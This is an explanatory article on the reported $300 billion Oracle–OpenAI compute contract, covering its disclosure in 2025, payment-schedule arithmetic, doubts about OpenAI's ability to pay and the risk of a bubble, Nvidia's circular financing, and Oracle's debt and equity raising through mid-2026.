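# The $300 billion computing contract between Oracle and OpenAI

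## How the contract came to light, June to September 2025

In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, an American database and cloud-computing company, over roughly five years starting in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's *Oracle, OpenAI Sign $300 Billion Cloud Deal* made those terms public on 10 September 2025, citing unnamed sources. The Journal also reported a capacity of 4.5 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. Few cloud contracts, if any, have been larger. Spread evenly over five years, the price is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2025, which IT Channel Oxygen reports as $57.4 billion.

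### What OpenAI is renting

An AI model needs compute, meaning processing capacity, for training and every time somebody uses it. AI developers can own or rent the chips that provide it, which sit in data centres. Under this contract, OpenAI rents capacity from Oracle, which equips and operates the data centres.

Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* reports that Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told analysts that the company owns the equipment in its data centres but not the land or the buildings. Oracle's quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, *Form 10-Q* (2025), lists $99.8 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the end of August 2025, nearly all of them for data centres and with terms of ten to sixteen years. The filing does not link the leases to any one customer, but OpenAI's reported commitment lasts only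 about five years. If Oracle leases a building for OpenAI on such terms, it will need OpenAI to renew its contract, or another use for the building, well before the lease ends.

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. The Journal compared the contract's 4.5 gigawatts with the consumption of about four million American homes. OpenAI's first large site with Oracle, in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 gigawatts when complete, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2025. The contract therefore covers capacity equal to nearly four more sites of that size. OpenAI would pay $300 billion over the term, or about $67 billion per gigawatt.

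Until then OpenAI had depended on Microsoft, at one time exclusively. Sam Altman, its chief executive, complained in October 2024 that a lack of processing power had delayed the company's products, the same newsletter recalls. OpenAI did not drop Microsoft; it added suppliers. The vehicle for this was Stargate, a data-centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025, with a target of $500 billion and 10 gigawatts over four years. That target works out at $50 billion of investment per gigawatt. Set beside the $67 billion, it suggests that five years of OpenAI's payments would cover the cost of building and leave about a third on top, out of which Oracle would still have to find electricity, rent, staff and interest. (This is a rough comparison, since neither sum comes with a breakdown.)

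### An unnamed customer

The first public sign of the contract was one sentence in an Oracle filing of 30 June 2025. The filing contained remarks that Catz was about to make to colleagues, which Oracle published in advance under US fair-disclosure rules, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle signs $30 billion-a-year cloud contract, amid explosive growth*. Catz planned to say that Oracle had signed several large cloud agreements, including one that it expected to bring in "more than $30 billion in annual revenue starting in FY28". Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so fiscal 2028 begins in June 2027. The shares rose almost 9% at one point that day and closed up 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle wins cloud contract expected to generate $30B+ in annual revenue* (2025).

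Oracle did not name the customer, and early guesses were wrong. IT Channel Oxygen quotes Alex Smith, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, who thought it "can only be some type of government contract". Within days, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was buying 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for about $30 billion a year, and Verdict's *OpenAI secures $30bn cloud deal with Oracle* (2025) had repeated the report by 3 July. The annual sum was nearly three times what Oracle's whole data-centre infrastructure business had earned in its last fiscal year.

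On 22 July, the companies confirmed the capacity but not the price. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced an agreement to develop 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity in the United States, which together with Abilene would run more than two million chips. Some of the trade press overstated what had been confirmed. ETCentric's headline was *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*, but OpenAI's announcement gave no price.

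### The results of 9 September

The contract's size first appeared in Oracle's accounts as part of a total. On 9 September, Oracle (2025) reported a backlog of $455 billion, up 359% on a year earlier. The backlog, formally called remaining performance obligations, is the value of signed contracts that the company has not yet delivered. It had grown by $317 billion in one quarter, from $138 billion at the end of May. Catz attributed the increase to "four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three different customers".

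Oracle books revenue from its backlog only as it delivers capacity. In its quarterly filing, it expected just 10% of the $455 billion backlog to become revenue within twelve months. Cash may flow out for a while first, because the chips have to be in place before the customer can use them. In the quarter to 31 August, Oracle's operations brought in $8.1 billion and it spent $8.5 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data-centre equipment. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was negative $362 million. Catz told analysts on the results call that the shortfall over the preceding four quarters was $5.9 billion (AlphaStreet, *Oracle Corporation (ORCL) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). She expected capital expenditure of about $35 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $21.2 billion the year before.

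Oracle's quarterly results fell slightly short of Wall Street's expectations. According to Constellation Research, adjusted earnings were $1.47 a share, against an expected $1.48, and revenue was $14.9 billion, against an expected $15.04 billion. Hardly anyone cared, because Oracle had also published a revenue forecast for its cloud infrastructure business, which rents out computing power. It forecast $18 billion in fiscal 2026, then $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and $144 billion in the following four years. Catz said most of that revenue was already in the backlog.

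Oracle's shares rose by as much as 43% the next day, according to Opening Bell Daily (2025), and closed at $328.33, up 36%, according to Condon (2025), in *Oracle’s blockbuster earnings swell Larry Ellison’s fortune by $100 billion*. Semafor's *Oracle shares soar on AI contracts* (2025) reported that it was Oracle's best day since 1992. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder and chairman, owned about 40% of the company. He gained $89 billion that day, the largest one-day gain recorded on Bloomberg's index, according to its *Larry Ellison’s $89 Billion One-Day Wealth Boom Shatters Records* (2025). He was the world's richest person for much of the day, but by the close Elon Musk was ahead again, with $384.2 billion to Ellison's $383.2 billion.

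Investors bid up Oracle's shares at the opening bell without knowing the main source of the new backlog. On the call, Catz had listed OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Nvidia and AMD as companies with which Oracle had signed significant contracts, but that made five names for three customers, and she gave no sums for any of them. Only afterwards did the Journal report that most of the new $317 billion came from OpenAI. By then investors had treated the increase as a sign of broad demand for Oracle's cloud, although, if the Journal was right, it came largely from one customer's commitment.

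### Thirty billion a year or sixty

The June filing and the September report appear to describe the same contract. The July and September press reports both give a capacity of 4.5 gigawatts, and the starting dates agree, since fiscal 2028 begins in mid-2027. However, five years at $30 billion a year comes to $150 billion, half of what the Journal reported.

The likeliest explanation is that the bill grows. Oracle will not hand over 4.5 gigawatts on the first day, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) describes revenue that increases each year as more data centres come online. On that reading "more than $30 billion" is the first year's revenue and $60 billion the average. (SiliconANGLE also set the $60 billion against the roughly $10 billion of annual revenue that OpenAI had disclosed in June.)

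To check this, the table compares Oracle's forecast with two simple payment schedules that each total $300 billion, assuming payments begin with fiscal 2028. Both schedules are only calculations, as neither company has published one.

| Fiscal year | Oracle's forecast for all cloud infrastructure | Contract, if even | Contract, if it rises in equal steps from $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $73bn | $60bn | $30bn |
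| 2029 | $114bn | $60bn | $45bn |
| 2030 | $144bn | $60bn | $60bn |
| 2031 | no forecast | $60bn | $75bn |
| 2032 | no forecast | $60bn | $90bn |

Equal payments of $60 billion a year fit poorly with Oracle's revenue forecast. They would leave $13 billion in fiscal 2028 for all other infrastructure customers, less than the $18 billion Oracle expected from the whole infrastructure business in fiscal 2026, before the contract started.

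The rising schedule fits better, but not after August 2030. In its quarterly filing, Oracle expected 25% of the backlog to become revenue in months 13 to 36, another 34% in months 37 to 60, and 31% after that. That last share is about $141 billion from all customers. If OpenAI's payments rose in equal steps, OpenAI alone would pay about $146 billion in that period. So either the payments climb quickly at first and then level off, or some of the $300 billion was not in the August backlog.

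Another possibility is that the $300 billion combines the June contract with a second one, because if three customers signed four contracts, one of them signed two. Nothing on the public record rules that out. The best guess seems to be that payments rise early and then flatten, but the question can't be settled without the payment schedule.

### Who has confirmed the figure

On the day of the Journal's report, accounts of the companies' response differed. SiliconANGLE wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the agreement. *OpenAI and Oracle reportedly ink historic cloud computing deal* (Szkutak, 2025), published by TechCrunch, said that Oracle declined to comment and that OpenAI did not respond. SiliconANGLE's account is weaker because it quotes no statement from OpenAI.

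In July 2026 the financial newsletter capefearadvisors reported, in *Oracle, Adding It Up*, that it had searched Oracle's filings and both companies' own communications for the $300 billion figure and found it in neither. It concluded that the joint Stargate announcements "state no dollar amount".

On that point the newsletter is wrong. On 23 September 2025, thirteen days after the Journal's report, OpenAI (2025) announced five more Stargate sites and returned to the July agreement with Oracle, now for "up to" 4.5 gigawatts. This time OpenAI gave a sum, calling the deal "a partnership that exceeds $300 billion" over the next five years. Oracle also put its name to the figure. SoftBank Group published the same text as *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* (2025), a release in the names of all three companies that quotes Clay Magouyrk, by then Oracle's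 chief executive.

The announcement is less specific than the Journal's report. It describes a "partnership" rather than a "purchase" and does not mention 2027 or any schedule of payments. Its five-year period is also hard to take literally. Five years from September 2025 would end in September 2030, but Oracle said in its filing that it expected only 69% of its backlog, about $314 billion, to become revenue by the end of August 2030. OpenAI's $300 billion would leave about $14 billion of that for all of Oracle's other contracts, and the backlog had already been $138 billion before the summer's big deals. The Journal's version, in which the five years begin in 2027, fits Oracle's numbers much better.

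The newsletter's other finding still holds. Neither company has publicly tied the $300 billion to the backlog or identified OpenAI as the customer in the June filing, and Oracle's later annual report attributes the growth only to "certain significant cloud contracts". The claim that OpenAI accounts for most of the $317 billion still rests on the Journal's unnamed sources, and investors had to rely on them to learn how much of Oracle's backlog depended on OpenAI. The claim is very probably right, because the two companies date their contract of more than $300 billion to July, which falls in the quarter from June to August, and no other customer on Catz's list had announced anything close to that size.

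## Doubts about payment and a bubble, September to December 2025

If the Journal was right, most of Oracle's new backlog would become revenue only if OpenAI could pay for it, and critics doubted that at once. Nolan (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the ‘AI bubble’*, collected several of their reactions within a week. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's economics, called the deal "peak bubble" and said OpenAI did not have the money. Ophir Gottlieb, who runs the research firm Capital Market Laboratories, asked how a company with $10 billion of revenue would spend $60 billion a year. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, does not believe in an AI bubble but still found investors' confusion understandable: OpenAI was promising $300 billion before it had approval to convert to a for-profit structure. (It completed the conversion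 at the end of October.)

Marcus also called the contract "apparently non-binding". That is probably wrong if Oracle has counted the contract in its backlog. But as Nolan points out, customers can delay, renegotiate or even cancel parts of what they have signed, and it is hard to enforce a contract against a customer without money.

### The bill and the revenue

Press reports that autumn put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion. The contract averages $60 billion a year, 4.6 times that amount. Revenue would have to more than double in 2026, and again in 2027, to equal the payments to Oracle, with nothing left for staff or other suppliers.

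OpenAI was planning for roughly that much growth. It projected revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, according to internal figures that the Journal reported during the autumn and Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) collected in a letter to Altman. The table compares these projections with the even and rising payment schedules used earlier, converted to calendar years assuming that payments begin in June 2027.

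| Calendar year | OpenAI's projected revenue | Oracle's bill, if even | Oracle's bill, if rising from $30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (June onwards) | $60bn | $35bn (58% of revenue) | $18bn (29%) |
| 2028 | $100bn | $60bn (60%) | $39bn (39%) |
| 2030 | $200bn | $60bn (30%) | $69bn (34%) |

If everything goes to plan, OpenAI can pay Oracle, but the payments would take roughly 40% to 60% of its 2028 revenue. If revenue that year were half the projection, they would take at least 78% of it, or more than 100% if the payments were spread evenly over the contract.

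Oracle is also only one of OpenAI's suppliers. On 6 November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout* (2025). Oracle's contract is about a fifth of that total, which averages $175 billion a year, more than thirteen times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Microsoft's share is $250 billion, according to Warren. The investor Tomasz Tunguz lists smaller commitments of $38 billion to Amazon and $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI data centres.

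Warren calculated that OpenAI would fall up to $300 billion short even if it spent every dollar of revenue from 2028 to 2033 on these commitments. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that revenue stops growing at $200 billion and in leaving out 2026 and 2027, but far too optimistic in assuming that OpenAI has no other costs. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 alone, by Warren's account, and did not project a profit until 2030. Until then, part of the money for Oracle has to come from investors, so the contract depends on their willingness to keep funding OpenAI as well as on ChatGPT's sales.

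Altman got the question directly on a podcast released on 31 October. The host, the investor Brad Gerstner, asked how a company with $13 billion of revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, recounts the answer: revenue was "well more" than that and growing steeply, and OpenAI was making "a forward bet" that ChatGPT would keep growing and that newer businesses, such as consumer devices and renting out computing power, would become important. When Gerstner suggested revenue of $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, Altman replied, "How about '27?" Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, added that OpenAI had beaten every business plan of its that he had seen. (Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and a large supplier to it.)

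A week later Altman gave a firmer number, an annualised run rate above $20 billion by the end of the year. Some outlets misreported this as revenue for 2025. A run rate is typically one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so $20 billion means about $1.7 billion in December. OpenAI had taken in $4.3 billion in the first half, and growing from there to $1.7 billion a month would bring the year's total to roughly $13 billion. The figure is therefore consistent with the critics' starting point. It makes $30 billion in 2026 look attainable, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028.

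The technology writer Ed Zitron argued in *Oracle and OpenAI Are Full Of Crap* that neither company could keep its side of the contract, because OpenAI would run out of cash and Oracle could not build in time. The developer Vantage was borrowing $38 billion for two sites, in Texas and Wisconsin, and as far as Zitron could tell, construction had started at only one. Some of his arithmetic was wrong. He fitted the whole $300 billion into the years up to 2030, which inflated the early bills. At one point he also put Oracle's supply of compute to OpenAI at $70 billion in fiscal 2027, although Oracle forecast $32 billion for its entire infrastructure business that year. His doubt about the building schedule was more reasonable. Oracle delivered about 400 megawatts of new capacity in the quarter to November, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Oracle Corporation Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*. At that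 pace, 4.5 gigawatts would take nearly three years, even if all of it went to OpenAI.

Zitron's two objections partly cancel out, though. Neither company has published the terms, but if OpenAI pays only as Oracle delivers capacity, a delay in building the data centres would also delay the payments. OpenAI would not owe $60 billion a year for capacity that did not exist. This would protect OpenAI much better than Oracle, which has to buy the chips before it is paid.

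### Relying on one customer

In mid-September the credit rating agency Moody's warned about Oracle's reliance on large commitments from a few AI companies, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2025). Moody's described Oracle's building programme as effectively one of the world's largest project financings, a type of lending in which repayment depends on the income from a single project. It expected Oracle's debt to reach four times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and its free cash flow to stay negative "for an extended period". Moody's left the rating at Baa2, towards the lower end of investment grade, but had already changed the outlook to negative in July.

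Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* raised its estimate of what Oracle's shares were worth from $205 to $330, but still forecast three years of negative free cash flow.

If the whole $300 billion was in the August backlog, OpenAI accounted for 66% of it. Oracle then worked to reduce that share. Clay Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, told analysts on 16 October that Oracle had signed $65 billion of infrastructure contracts in 30 days. According to MarketWatch's *Oracle's stock rises*, there were seven contracts with four customers, including Meta but not OpenAI. By the end of November the backlog had grown to $523 billion, and OpenAI's share had fallen to 57% on the same assumption. One of the new commitments came from Nvidia, which sells Oracle its chips and so has a strong interest in Oracle's growth.

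Oracle's other answer was that it could find new customers for the capacity. Its management said it could reassign AI capacity from one customer to another within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. This is technically believable, since many AI developers use the same Nvidia chips and Oracle has more than 700 AI infrastructure customers. Finding enough paying demand is harder. Zitron roughly estimated the whole market for rented AI compute in 2025 at $40 billion, less than OpenAI's average annual bill. The market could be several times larger by 2028, and if OpenAI lost customers to a rival, the rival would presumably want the capacity. But if OpenAI couldn't pay because demand for AI was generally disappointing, Oracle would have to find new customers while others were cutting back.

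### Nvidia's money

On 22 September, less than two weeks after the Journal's report, Nvidia and OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The two companies still had to settle the details.

Critics saw circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer whose spending returns to the supplier. With Oracle in the middle, the money for one gigawatt would move like this:

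1. Oracle buys the chips from Nvidia, for about $35 billion, and installs them.
2. OpenAI starts using the capacity, and Nvidia invests about $10 billion in OpenAI.
3. OpenAI pays Oracle for the capacity, partly with Nvidia's money.
4. Oracle uses the payments to cover the cost of the chips, or to buy more.

*Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) attributes the $35 billion figure to NewStreet Research. On these numbers, Nvidia supplies $10 billion and sells $35 billion of chips, so at least $25 billion of its sales depend on money from other sources. The circular part of Oracle's contract is smaller still. If all 4.5 gigawatts counted towards the 10 (OpenAI did not say whether they do), Nvidia would put in up to $45 billion, or 15% of the $300 billion. OpenAI and Oracle also date their agreement to July, so OpenAI committed itself before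 Nvidia had publicly promised anything, although Warren's letter places the Oracle deal after Nvidia's.

Suppliers in many industries finance their customers. This is fine when the buyer's own customers will eventually pay enough to cover the purchase, and the supplier takes on the risk of waiting for that money. Such financing inflates demand when the purchase happens only because the supplier paid for it and no later customer would cover the full cost. Kahn's extreme example is Global Crossing, a fibre-optic company of the dot-com years. It paid other companies for services, often at the end of a quarter, and they agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value. Both sides could report sales although no outside money had come in.

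OpenAI falls somewhere between these cases. Its $13 billion of revenue comes from outside the loop. But it spends far more than it earns, so its orders for compute reflect what investors will fund as well as what users will pay for. Nvidia would be one of those investors, and its backing also helps OpenAI to borrow. Kahn reports that start-ups have paid as much as 15% interest on data-centre loans, compared with 6% to 9% for a large established company, and that Nvidia's support moves its partners towards the lower rates. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to parents co-signing a mortgage and saw "bubble-like behavior" in the deals.

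The usual comparison was with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent customers money to buy their equipment. Kahn writes that just before the crash, customer financing exceeded 10% of annual revenue at Cisco and Nortel, and 123% of combined earnings at the five largest makers. The customers had installed far more fibre than anyone needed, and many went bankrupt, leaving the manufacturers with bad debts. Tunguz notes that Lucent's revenue fell 69% between 1999 and 2002.

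UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* called the telecoms parallel weak. UBS estimated that the OpenAI arrangement would bring in up to 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue, which it put at $272 billion. That share counts chip sales rather than financing, so it is not comparable with the similar telecoms figure. The $10 billion that Nvidia would invest for the first gigawatt is under 4% of its revenue, well below Cisco's or Nortel's level, although three gigawatts in one year would bring it to about 11%. UBS also noted that Nvidia would pay in stages and could stop, and that the four largest technology companies would still generate $203 billion of free cash flow in 2025 after their investments.

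The last point barely applies to Oracle, which isn't one of the four and already had negative free cash flow. UBS acknowledged that some parts of the industry were financially weaker. Oracle and OpenAI seem likely to be among them, and the telecoms comparison fits them better than it fits Nvidia.

### What Oracle earns from renting out chips

In early October, attention turned to whether the business would be worth having even if OpenAI paid. The technology news site The Information had obtained internal Oracle documents that showed thin profits from renting out Nvidia chips. In the quarter to August, Oracle made about $125 million in gross profit on about $900 million in revenue from these rentals, a margin of 14%, according to Chang and Chen in *Oracle's cloud business reportedly posts just 14% gross margin despite AI demand*. Oracle declined to comment. Sun (2025) reports that Oracle lost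 nearly $100 million on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest at the time, while older chips helped its margins. Oracle's shares fell by as much as 5% on the news, according to Peers in *The AI Profit Fantasy*.

Oracle replied at its analyst meeting on 16 October. Magouyrk's presentation gave a gross margin of 30% to 40% for AI infrastructure. In its example, a project brings in $10 billion a year for six years and costs $6.4 billion a year, plus $570 million apparently spent before the first revenue arrives. That leaves a gross profit of $21 billion on revenue of $60 billion, or 35%. Magouyrk said the example was "illustrative of even the very largest customers", according to Ford (2025), in *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand*.

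On a $300 billion contract, a 35% margin would leave Oracle $105 billion and a 14% margin would leave it $42 billion, both before interest, overheads and tax.

The two figures can both be right, because Oracle's is a projection over a project's whole life and The Information's covers one quarter in a business that was constantly opening new sites. By a rough calculation from the running costs in Oracle's example, $900 million of rentals should have earned about $324 million, some $200 million more than The Information reported. If start-up costs are $570 million for every $10 billion of annual revenue, Oracle would spend $200 million to open sites that bring in $3.5 billion a year. In the next quarter, its infrastructure revenue rose from $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion, an increase of $3.2 billion at an annual rate. Start-up costs could therefore explain most of the gap, and the losses on the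 newest chips fit that explanation. This doesn't prove that 35% is achievable. The Information also reported that Oracle had given big discounts to win large customers, which would reduce its margins for as long as those contracts last.

Analysts were fairly satisfied. Anurag Rana of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the disclosure could "help quell concerns about lower profitability". Oracle also raised its forecast for infrastructure revenue in fiscal 2030 from $144 billion to $166 billion. Its shares still fell as much as 8.2% the next day. Brad Sills of Bank of America wrote that the main question was how fast Oracle could supply the data centres, given shortages of land, buildings, energy and chips.

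### The government backstop

On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, explained at a Wall Street Journal event how the industry might pay for its chips. She mentioned banks, private equity and the government, which could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under such a guarantee, taxpayers would have to repay lenders if the borrower could not. Friar noted that lenders would then charge less interest and lend more of the purchase price. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop* (2025). She added that there was nothing to announce.

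The remark did damage because it seemed to confirm critics' claim that OpenAI did not know how it would pay. Friar withdrew it almost immediately, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. On 6 November, Altman wrote in a long post that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that other companies would carry on if it failed. The same day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, as Duffy recounts in *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*.

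Marcus and others then found a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. In it, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of grid equipment. He also wanted Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres. Altman replied that these proposals were for the whole sector, not for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (2025).

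Altman's denial was narrowly accurate, since the loan guarantees in the letter were for manufacturers, not data centres. The tax credit, worth 35% of the investment according to Warren, is harder to reconcile with his denial. At Stargate's target cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts would cost $225 billion. If all of that qualified, whoever owned the buildings and equipment would receive a credit of about $79 billion, which would be a very large public contribution to the contract, though not a bailout. In a letter to Sacks on 18 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren asked what support the administration was planning.

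### The shares and the December results

Oracle was able to sell $18 billion of bonds in September, but by November its shares had lost all of their 36% jump. A news report on LexisNexis from before the December results attributes a selloff in Oracle's shares and bonds to fears of a bubble and to the lack of detail about how OpenAI would fund its spending. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) reports a Financial Times estimate, published on 28 November, that OpenAI's suppliers of data centres, chips and compute had taken on about $96 billion of debt. Because OpenAI's partners were doing much of the borrowing, investors who worried about OpenAI, which has no listed shares, could sell Oracle's instead.

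On 10 December Oracle (2025) reported its results for the quarter to November. The backlog had grown by $68 billion, which Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, attributed to Meta, Nvidia and others. Infrastructure revenue was up 68% on the year before. Total revenue was $16.1 billion, against the $16.2 billion analysts expected, according to Futurum Group's *Oracle Q2 FY 2026*. Earnings looked strong partly because they included a $2.7 billion gain from selling Oracle's stake in the chip designer Ampere.

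Oracle's spending had grown faster still. Its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash during the quarter, but its capital expenditure was $12 billion, which left free cash flow at negative $10 billion, a far larger shortfall than in the previous quarter. According to Converge Digest, Oracle also expected to spend about $15 billion more over the fiscal year than it had forecast in September. That would raise the total from $35 billion to about $50 billion. Oracle left its revenue forecast for the year unchanged.

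Oracle's shares fell. Investors had overlooked a similar miss in September because of the backlog. The backlog was even larger in December, but investors now wanted to know how Oracle would pay for the data centres.

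## How Oracle raised the money, January to August 2026

Oracle has to pay for the chips in a data centre before it can charge anyone for using them. At NewStreet Research's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 4.5 gigawatts would need about $158 billion of chips. Rent from the first sites can help pay for later ones, so Oracle doesn't need the whole sum at once. But OpenAI's payments start only in 2027, and until then the money has to come from Oracle's other customers, its lenders and its shareholders.

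Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report, gives an idea of how much money was tied up in this way. At the end of May 2026 Oracle had $40.0 billion of construction in progress, mainly servers and other equipment that it had not yet put to use. A year earlier the figure was $16.5 billion. (Both figures cover all of Oracle's customers.)

### The bondholders' lawsuit and the February plan

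On 14 January 2026, bondholders led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle, Ellison, Catz and 16 underwriting banks in a New York state court. They had bought bonds in Oracle's $18 billion sale the previous September. According to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026), they alleged that Oracle's offering documents said it "may" need to borrow more when it was already planning to. Seven weeks after the sale, banks were arranging $38 billion of loans for two data centres for OpenAI, in Texas and Wisconsin, and the bonds fell in value. Oracle declined to comment on the lawsuit.

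The complaint treats the $38 billion as Oracle's borrowing, which is probably wrong. The developer Vantage appears to have been borrowing that money for the same two sites. Oracle's own debt was about $108 billion at the end of November, only $15 billion more than in May, so little or none of the $38 billion can have been on its books. The bondholders could reply that Oracle's rent will repay those loans, which makes Oracle riskier no matter who borrowed the money.

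On 1 February, Oracle (2026) said it planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year to build capacity for customers including AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok and xAI. About half would come from a single bond sale, after which Oracle expected to issue no more bonds in 2026. The rest would come from convertible preferred stock and a programme to sell up to $20 billion of ordinary shares gradually at market prices.

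The promise of a single bond sale mattered to lenders, because a company's existing bonds tend to lose value when it keeps issuing new ones. Bank of America's analysts called the lack of clarity about borrowing by the big cloud companies "the key risk going into 2026" (Fortune, 2026). Within days Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock, and it later reported that investors had ordered substantially more than it was selling (Oracle, 2026).

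Oracle's shares fell 2.5% on the first trading day after it announced the plan, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). Shareholders were also reacting to a Wall Street Journal report over the weekend that Nvidia might back away from its plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle responded that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments". Suppliers do not usually say this about their customers, and the statement fits the critics' view that the contract depended on OpenAI's investors. The next day a shareholder filed a separate class action over Oracle's statements about its cloud infrastructure business, to which Oracle says it has good defences.

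### What the money cost

The February bonds cost Oracle more than the September ones. The table compares the annual interest, or coupon, on bonds of similar length, as listed in the annual report.

| Length of bond | September 2025 | February 2026 | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% | 0.50 |
| 7 years | 4.80% | 5.35% | 0.55 |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% | 0.50 |
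| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% | 0.675 |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% | 0.75 |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% | 0.75 |

The newsletter capefearadvisors compared the three longest bonds, where the increase was 67 to 75 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), but cautioned that this does not isolate credit risk. A coupon combines a base rate, roughly what the US government would pay, with a spread that compensates lenders for the borrower's risk. Oracle's annual report doesn't separate the two. If government rates rose over those five months, every company would have had to pay more to borrow.

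Oracle's floating-rate notes are a partial answer, because they pay a fixed margin on top of a benchmark overnight rate, and the margin can be compared separately from that rate. In February 2025 Oracle paid a margin of 0.76 percentage points on three-and-a-half-year notes. In February 2026 it paid 1.11 points on three-year notes. Lenders therefore wanted more for taking on Oracle's risk, even on a slightly shorter loan. But each issue was only $500 million, Oracle issued no floating-rate notes in September 2025, and margins also move with investors' appetite for corporate debt in general. Some of the increase in coupons probably reflects worry about Oracle, but it is hard to say how much.

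The extra interest on the six February bonds in the table is about $130 million a year, which is small compared with Oracle's total interest bill of $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle's credit line requires its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation to be at least three times its net interest. They were nearly eight times net interest, by a rough calculation from the annual report.

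Total debt is a more serious limit. By the same rough measure, Oracle's borrowings at the end of May were about 4.3 times its earnings, above the four times that Moody's had expected, though Moody's makes its own adjustments, so its figure will differ. Oracle warns in the annual report that a lower credit rating could raise its borrowing costs, affect the terms and availability of data-centre leases, and force it to put up more collateral. This is why it planned to get half of the money from shareholders.

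The equity half came at a bad time. The preferred stock pays 6.5% a year and converts into ordinary shares in January 2029, at a rate that depends on the share price. The conversion terms correspond to share prices between about $160 and $200. The lower price in such deals is normally the share price at the time of sale, so Oracle's shares had probably lost about half their value since closing at $328.33 on 10 September 2025. At $160, selling the full $20 billion of ordinary shares would add about 4% to the number outstanding. Oracle had not sold any of them by the end of May.

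### The accounts for fiscal 2026

Oracle (2026) published its results for the year on 10 June. Its cloud infrastructure business brought in $18.1 billion, almost exactly what Catz had forecast in September. But capital expenditure came to $55.7 billion, compared with the $35 billion Oracle had expected in September and the $50 billion it still expected in March.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
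| Cash from operations | $20.8bn | $32.0bn |
| Capital expenditure | $21.2bn | $55.7bn |
| Free cash flow | –$0.4bn | –$23.7bn |
| Borrowings at year end | $92.6bn | $129.5bn |

Oracle raised far more than it needed to cover the year's shortfall. It took in $43 billion from bonds and $5 billion from preferred stock, and its cash and securities rose from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion by the end of the year. Much of the money it raised was therefore still available for fiscal 2027.

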